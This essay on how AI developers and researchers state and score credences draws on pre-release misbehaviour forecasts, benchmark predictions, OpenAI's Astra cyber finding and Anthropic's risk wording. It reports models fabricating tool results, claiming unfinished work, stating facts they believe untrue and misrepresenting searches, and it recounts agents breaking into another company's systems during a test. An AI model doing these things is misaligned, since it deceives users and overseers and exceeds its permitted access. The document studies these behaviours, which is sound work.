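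Correcting the sizes of Opus 5.5's predictions wouldn't help much either, because its main shortcoming is in telling good ideas from bad ones. If predictions and outcomes both average close to zero, the uncorrected predictions leave about 54% of the variance unexplained, and multiplying them all by 0.8 would reduce that to 51%.

None of the five models stated how sure it was, so the study can't test whether their confidence tracks their accuracy. *The Little Scientist* (2026) comes closer by having AI agents state a range for their code's score before running it. Across five versions of the setup, the actual score fell inside the range only 32 to 61% of the time. The agents were overconfident, unless the ranges were intended to contain the score only about half the time. In four of the five versions, most scores outside the range fell below it, so the agents were also too optimistic. The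 agents' predictions didn't improve as a run went on, even though the agents could see their earlier ones.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Judging whether a new model deceives its users more often than the last one is quite different from the competition tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested claims of that kind at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then graded the replies, using separate instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour it found was the forecast, which they checked after the new model's release by having GPT-5 grade real conversations in the same way.

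Williams and colleagues did this for three models. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Only those 20 of the 60 forecasts were therefore blind.

Across all 60, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the behaviour is rare or common. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would also have produced a high correlation. Against the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 and GPT-5.2's rates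 had one of about 0.87. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
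| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which was almost exactly right. It also predicted that the rate of stating untrue facts would halve, but that rate rose.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than assuming unchanged rates, and the results didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the overall comparison depends heavily on a few common kinds. The April forecasts had looked better than assuming unchanged rates, though not significantly, until the team noticed it had copied GPT-5.2's rate of stating untrue facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

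They point out that the simulation did better on the changes that mattered, beating the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Like the slope in Bansal and colleagues' study, this comparison is flawed because it selects cases by their outcome. Assuming no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. Among the 8 categories where the simulation *forecast* a change of at least that size, it beat the old rates in 4, going by the published rates.

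The simulation compares more favourably with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover only forbidden content such as hate or harassment. Over the three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts for 7. The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes and don't treat the result as confirmed.

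The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about 3. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, and calculate that without such differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. The diagnosis is plausible, but they made it after seeing the error, and another release would be a better test.

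GPT-5 graded both the simulated conversations used for the forecast and the real ones, so the study tests whether the simulation predicts GPT-5's grades, and GPT-5's mistakes can cancel out. If it missed half of all lies about tools in both sets of conversations, the forecast would look just as accurate. Williams and colleagues checked their graders and acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Anyone assigning a credence to "GPT-5.4 lies about its tools more often than GPT-5.2" still has to consider whether the grader treats the two models' replies equally.

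The forecasts are also single rates without ranges, so we can check their accuracy but not whether their confidence is calibrated. Knowing that the forecast for calculator hacking was much less reliable than the one for lying about tools would help someone decide whether to release a model.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

People have a longer record of predicting benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports AI experts' predictions, made in late 2025, of how well the best model would do in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports AI experts' predictions of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the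 end of 2026. Earlier, 421 other people predicted scores for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through its monthly newsletter and X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares those predictions with the results.

| Quantity | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | AI experts | 14% | at least 33% |
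| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | AI experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 1.1 | 1.13 |

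The Forecasting Research Institute takes the first result as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But the test was small. According to a reader's comment under the article, it had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and the experts' 14% means about two. The second row also suggests that experts underestimate progress, since the best model had almost reached the forecast with more than seven months of 2026 left. The AI Digest group was closer on most benchmarks and too high on one. Its members already expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would surpass people at every task by 2030, so their success doesn't show that researchers in general would have done as well.

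A median forecast provides little information about calibration. An expert whose central guess was 14% might have given a 0.3 chance to a score above 30%, and would then have been only mildly surprised by the result.

The 2022 tournament that the previous section mentioned did ask for probabilities. As *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports, these were the chances that the two groups gave to what language models and other AI systems went on to achieve:

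| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four outcomes would normally be too few to judge calibration, and these four are closely related, because faster progress than expected would make all of them happen. But however strong the connection, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and at most 8.6% by the experts'. The group figures don't show how any one person did, but they are evidence that superforecasters were overconfident about slow progress in AI. Superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology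 in general, since both groups overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance.

Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change. This is the second study in which that rule was hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, and there is weak evidence that it beat the rule. One researcher's credence about next year's models may therefore be much less reliable than a combination of several people's.

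### People against models

The model in Wen and colleagues' study outperformed people, but it had practised on 6,000 pairs, while the people had no such practice and nine minutes to think. The study therefore does not establish that language models now judge research better than researchers do. Bansal and colleagues tested much newer models but no people. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found little difference between models, which predicted 14 to 26% of experimental outcomes correctly, and experts, who predicted about 20%.

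People who forecast regularly seem to have kept their lead over models for longer on general questions about future events. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes contests on Metaculus, a forecasting website, between AI systems and the site's best human forecasters. The people won by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments, and were still ahead of every individual system in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new models with forecasts people made in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, since the people and the new models answered different questions two years apart.

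### Claims that nobody has scored

All these forecasts concern scores and rates. Claims that a component computes some function, or that a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, are harder to judge, and forecasters' success with benchmarks may not carry over to them. Forecasters can extend past trends in benchmark scores, but they have no such trend to use when predicting whether an attention head carries an operation that can be moved from one prompt to another.

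Researchers could still forecast parts of such claims. Before Quirke ran the transfer tests, for example, they could have given each of the eight heads or sets of heads a probability of passing. Someone who gave each a probability of 0.7, because it had already passed three tests, would have had a Brier penalty of 0.49 every time, compared with 0.04 for someone who gave each 0.2. Eight related results are far too few to show how well calibrated anyone is, but a journal or research group that routinely collected such forecasts would have hundreds within a few years.

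With a small change, Wen and colleagues' design could test whether machine-learning researchers are right more often when they are more confident, which none of these studies has measured. It would ask researchers for a credence in each choice instead of only an answer, and use several hundred pairs instead of 45.

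## Decisions that need a yes or a no

A researcher can hold a credence of 0.3 in the claim that a new model can break into well-protected computers, and keep revising it for years, but the company that built the model has to either release it or hold it back. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, compares betting that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating with stepping onto it. Someone who bets can stake as much or as little as her confidence warrants, but someone who steps onto the ice can't adjust her risk in this way.

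### Whether scientists must accept or reject

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science. His premise is that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must first decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. Rudner would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

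One of his examples is the 5% significance level, a common standard in statistics, which he takes to mean being wrong one time in twenty. The level limits only how often a test accepts a hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Suppose 10 out of 100 hypotheses are true and the test detects 8 of them. At the 5% level, it will also accept about 4.5 of the 90 false ones, so 36% of the accepted hypotheses will be wrong. To control that percentage, researchers have to consider how probable the hypotheses were before the test.

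Jeffrey thinks Rudner's conclusion follows from his premise, but he rejects the premise. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it fairly probable that the batch contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough to give the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the child is put at risk, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet loses a vaccine he could reasonably have used. Jeffrey thinks the scientist should either state the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide, or decide separately for each use. A scientific law bears on so many different decisions that no single judgment of how serious an error would be fits them all.

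Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argues that settling on a probability of 0.9, for example, means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replies that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, even hypotheses about probabilities. He still considers this one of the strongest objections to his view, and grants that the difficulties may be fatal to it. He also admits that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a degree of confirmation.

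Jeffrey seems right about what goes on in a scientist's mind, since a person can be fairly confident of something without accepting any claim about probabilities. Rudner's reply works better against published figures. A researcher who puts 0.9 in a report has decided to stop testing, to trust a particular grader and to round the result, and she should make these decisions more carefully if lives depend on the answer. But they matter less than a verdict would. If her figure should have been 0.88, it misleads only readers for whom the difference would change a decision, whereas a mistaken "accept" can mislead everyone who relies on it.

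Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser who must describe a risk as "low" or "very low" has to round her credence one way or the other, and can reasonably consider which error would do more harm.

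### The action threshold

Suppose a developer estimates that wrongly withholding a harmless model would cost 1 unit and wrongly releasing a dangerous one would cost 19, while the right decision costs nothing in either case. If her credence that the model has the dangerous capability is p, then

expected cost of withholding = (1 − p) × 1,

expected cost of releasing = p × 19.

Withholding is better when 19p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is greater than 1/20, or 0.05. In general, the action threshold is the cost of wrongly withholding divided by the sum of the two costs. (The formula for when to believe a claim has the same form, but it uses the value of true and false beliefs instead of the costs of actions.)

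| Credence that the model is dangerous | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.98 | release |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | either |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.90 | withhold |
| 0.60 | 11.40 | 0.40 | withhold |

If the developer's confidence that the model has the capability is 0.10, she thinks the model probably lacks it, but she should act as if the model had it. Jeffrey gives a more extreme example from Plato, in which Socrates defends inquiry against the suspicion that it can never lead to knowledge. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge is valuable enough, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is only 0.001.

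The developer shouldn't then announce that the model has the capability. A company considering buying the model to find flaws in its own software might need a credence of 0.8 before paying for it, and the announcement would mislead the company, just as Jeffrey's vet would be misled. Defenders of yes-or-no belief can describe the developer's position too. On Ross and Schroeder's account, she may believe that the model is harmless and still not rely on that belief when so much is at stake.

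Developers also have more than two options. Suppose safeguards would cost 0.2 whether or not the model is dangerous, and would prevent 90% of the harm if it is. Releasing the model with safeguards then has an expected cost of 0.2 + 1.9p. The best choice is to release it freely if p is below about 0.01, release it with safeguards if p is between 0.01 and about 0.28, and withhold it if p is higher. At p = 0.10, the expected cost is 0.39 with safeguards and 0.90 for withholding. The developer would think the model is harmless at both p = 0.005 and p = 0.10, so someone who heard only that she thinks so couldn't tell whether she should release it freely or with safeguards.

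### OpenAI's finding on Astra

AI companies use "threshold" in another sense, for how capable a model must be before special rules apply to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention;
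- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

An internal committee at OpenAI reviews the test results and can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. These options are close to the three attitudes of yes-or-no belief: believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but the final finding also reflects "holistic judgment". The 2025 framework doesn't specify how confident the committee must be.

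In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra, a model it had not yet released. The table shows what OpenAI said and did, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date | Stated belief | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capability | Stricter security; a pause in work on Astra that didn't yet meet it; monitoring of all Astra agents |
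| 18 August | Astra "may have" it | The strictest security for all work on Astra; many tasks still on hold |
| 1 September | "We now believe" Astra meets the threshold | Release planned, with the most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a group of testers |

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" means only that OpenAI's credence is above zero, or above whatever level it considers negligible. The phrase would be true whether that credence was 0.02 or 0.9. The precautions are more informative, because they show that OpenAI's credence was already above its threshold for tightening security. The 2025 framework calls for work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, which sounds like a higher bar than "cannot rule out".

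But nobody can infer OpenAI's credence from its actions. The same precautions would make sense for a company with a credence of 0.10 and an action threshold of 0.05, or a credence of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. That incident didn't involve Astra, but it contributed to a two-week pause in some training. The precautions also required substantial extra computing. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring, which also covered other models, added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run whatever it monitored.

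The evidence OpenAI published in September is strong but doesn't cover the whole claim. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. But the definition requires "many" systems and doesn't specify a number, so a reader could accept every result and still have a credence of only 0.9 that Astra meets it.

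As OpenAI became more confident that Astra was dangerous, it moved closer to releasing it. That would make no sense in the simple example above, where withholding a dangerous model has no downside. But OpenAI argues that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do, so withholding one has a downside even when the danger is real. It also judged that the new safeguards were good enough to make release acceptable. Someone could therefore agree entirely with its finding on Astra's capability and still disagree with its decision.

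Attaching duties to a "yes" can also discourage a developer from saying it. Under the 2025 framework, if a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A developer bound by such a rule has a reason to stay at "cannot rule out" until those are ready. OpenAI had a better reason to wait, since it used the 25 days between the first and last statements to run more tests, but outsiders can't easily tell which reason a developer has for waiting.

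### Two "no" verdicts with different safeguards

Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its model summaries. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic reached the same verdicts on three recent models but didn't protect them all in the same way:

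| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | treated as reached | not reached | the same as for the earlier Opus 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | treated as reached | not reached | the same as for the earlier Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | treated as reached | not reached | broader, with limits on some biology research |

"Treated as" describes a precaution more than a belief. Anthropic could reasonably treat a model as having reached CB-1 at a credence of 0.3, or even 0.05, if filters impose little burden and the harm would be great. The public can infer from the phrase which safeguards to expect, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is that the model could really help such a person.

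The CB-2 column contains a "no" for all three models, yet Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards than the other two. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 is well ahead of both at the skills needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic may think Opus 5.5 is more likely than the others to be over the CB-2 threshold, since tests are imperfect and a model close to the threshold is more likely to be misclassified. Or it may think that a model can do some of this harm without reaching CB-2. In either case, Anthropic's decision about safeguards used information that the yes-or-no verdict leaves out.

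### What "low" commits a writer to

Anthropic doesn't give a yes or a no on alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company didn't intend. It uses words such as "low". The wording has changed over several documents:

- Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe, "very low but not negligible".
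- In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.
- In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated "very low" for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model.
- In August, Anthropic raised its estimate to "low", a rating it has since given to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

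A writer who calls a risk "low" is committed to ranking it above a "very low" one. She probably also means that the risk is small enough for whatever she is about to do. But she isn't committed to a number. A risk could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and be "very low" throughout, so the statement about Sonnet 5 is compatible with a tenfold increase or a tiny one. It is also hard to show that the writer was wrong, because a catastrophe can happen even if its probability was low, and years without one don't show that the probability was low.

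What counts as a "low" probability also depends on the harm. A 1% chance of a delayed release is low. But if a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as withholding a safe model, the action threshold is about 0.01%, and a 1% chance of catastrophe is 100 times that threshold.

Anthropic explains that it raised its estimate because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it "less certain". Being less certain is a good reason to raise the estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company was sure that the chance of serious harm was 0.001. After some incidents, its credence in that figure falls to 0.9, and it gives the other 0.1 to a chance of 0.05. Its overall estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, almost six times higher, although it still thinks the old figure is probably right. Describing the risk as "low" doesn't distinguish this company from one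 that has measured the risk carefully and found it to be 0.0059.

OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped its two lowest levels, "low" and "medium", because they had played no practical part in the company's safety work. It seems sensible to judge any such word by whether it affects decisions. If a rating of "low" leads to the same decisions as "very low", a reader learns little from a change between them.

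### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, separates how probable a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. Since 2010, its guidance has given each likelihood term a range of probabilities. The last column shows what a developer with an action threshold of 0.05 could do if an adviser applied the term to the claim "this model has the dangerous capability".

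| Term | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | withhold |
| Very likely | 90–100% | withhold |
| Likely | 66–100% | withhold |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | withhold |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | can't tell |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | can't tell |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | release |

The scale is least helpful at this developer's threshold of 0.05, which falls inside the range for "very unlikely". For an action threshold of 0.0001, even "exceptionally unlikely" would be too vague. A scale for catastrophic risks would need terms for 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on.

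The IPCC's second scale runs from very low to very high confidence, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. In the 2007 report, these levels also had numbers, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The 2010 guidance removed the numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability. With both scales, the company in the example above could say that serious harm was still exceptionally unlikely but that it was now less confident in that judgement.

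Defining a word doesn't ensure that readers will use the definition. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". They did better when the numerical range appeared next to the word. These were members of the public reading about the climate, and regulators reading a safety report may do better. But if the report doesn't define "very low", regulators have no official range to consult, so their interpretations are likely to differ at least as much.

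### Numbers in public documents

Critics could fairly accuse a developer of false precision for publishing a credence of 0.07. Readers may take the second decimal place as a sign that the number was calculated, when it may have come from a committee's impression of a dozen tests. Newspapers would quote it without the caveats. Few developers have made enough scored forecasts to show whether events they give a probability of 0.07 happen 7% of the time.

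A committee that can't settle on one number can give a range, and sometimes that is enough to decide. If its credence is between 0.08 and 0.30, a developer whose threshold for withholding a model is 0.05 should withhold it, and a more precise number wouldn't change that. If the range is 0.01 to 0.10, the tests don't establish which side of the threshold the credence belongs on, and readers can see that more testing would be worthwhile. The word "low" is no more precise than either range, and it doesn't show whether the developer can already decide.

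The lack of a track record is a reason to start publishing credences. If OpenAI had published a credence on 7 August that it would eventually find Astra to be Critical, anyone could have scored it on 1 September. The Brier penalty would have been 0.36 for a credence of 0.4 and 0.04 for a credence of 0.8. An outside evaluator's finding would be a better test, because OpenAI would have been judging its own forecast, but even a self-judged forecast would have given readers more information than "cannot rule out".

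Developers are also more willing to give numbers elsewhere. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and it has published numerical forecasts of how often its models will misbehave. Those numbers are frequencies, which people can count, whereas a credence about a capability is a judgement. That difference justifies giving a wide range for the credence, but not withholding a number altogether.

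A more serious worry about publishing a number is that an executive who wants to release a model might press the committee to report 0.04 instead of 0.06. But the executive could also press it to write "very low" instead of "low", and outsiders would find that harder to detect. Publishing the action threshold beforehand would help, because the company couldn't quietly raise the threshold after getting a result above it. Rudner similarly thought that objectivity in science required people to be precise about the value judgements they were making.

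Suppose a developer reported a 5 to 20% chance that a model had the CB-2 capability, and said it would apply its broader safeguards if the chance was above 2%. A biologist who thought the estimate was too low could challenge the tests, and a legislator who thought the 2% threshold was too lax could challenge how the developer weighed the possible harm against the burden of the safeguards. If the developer wrote only "not reached", both might object without noticing that one disputed the estimate and the other the threshold.
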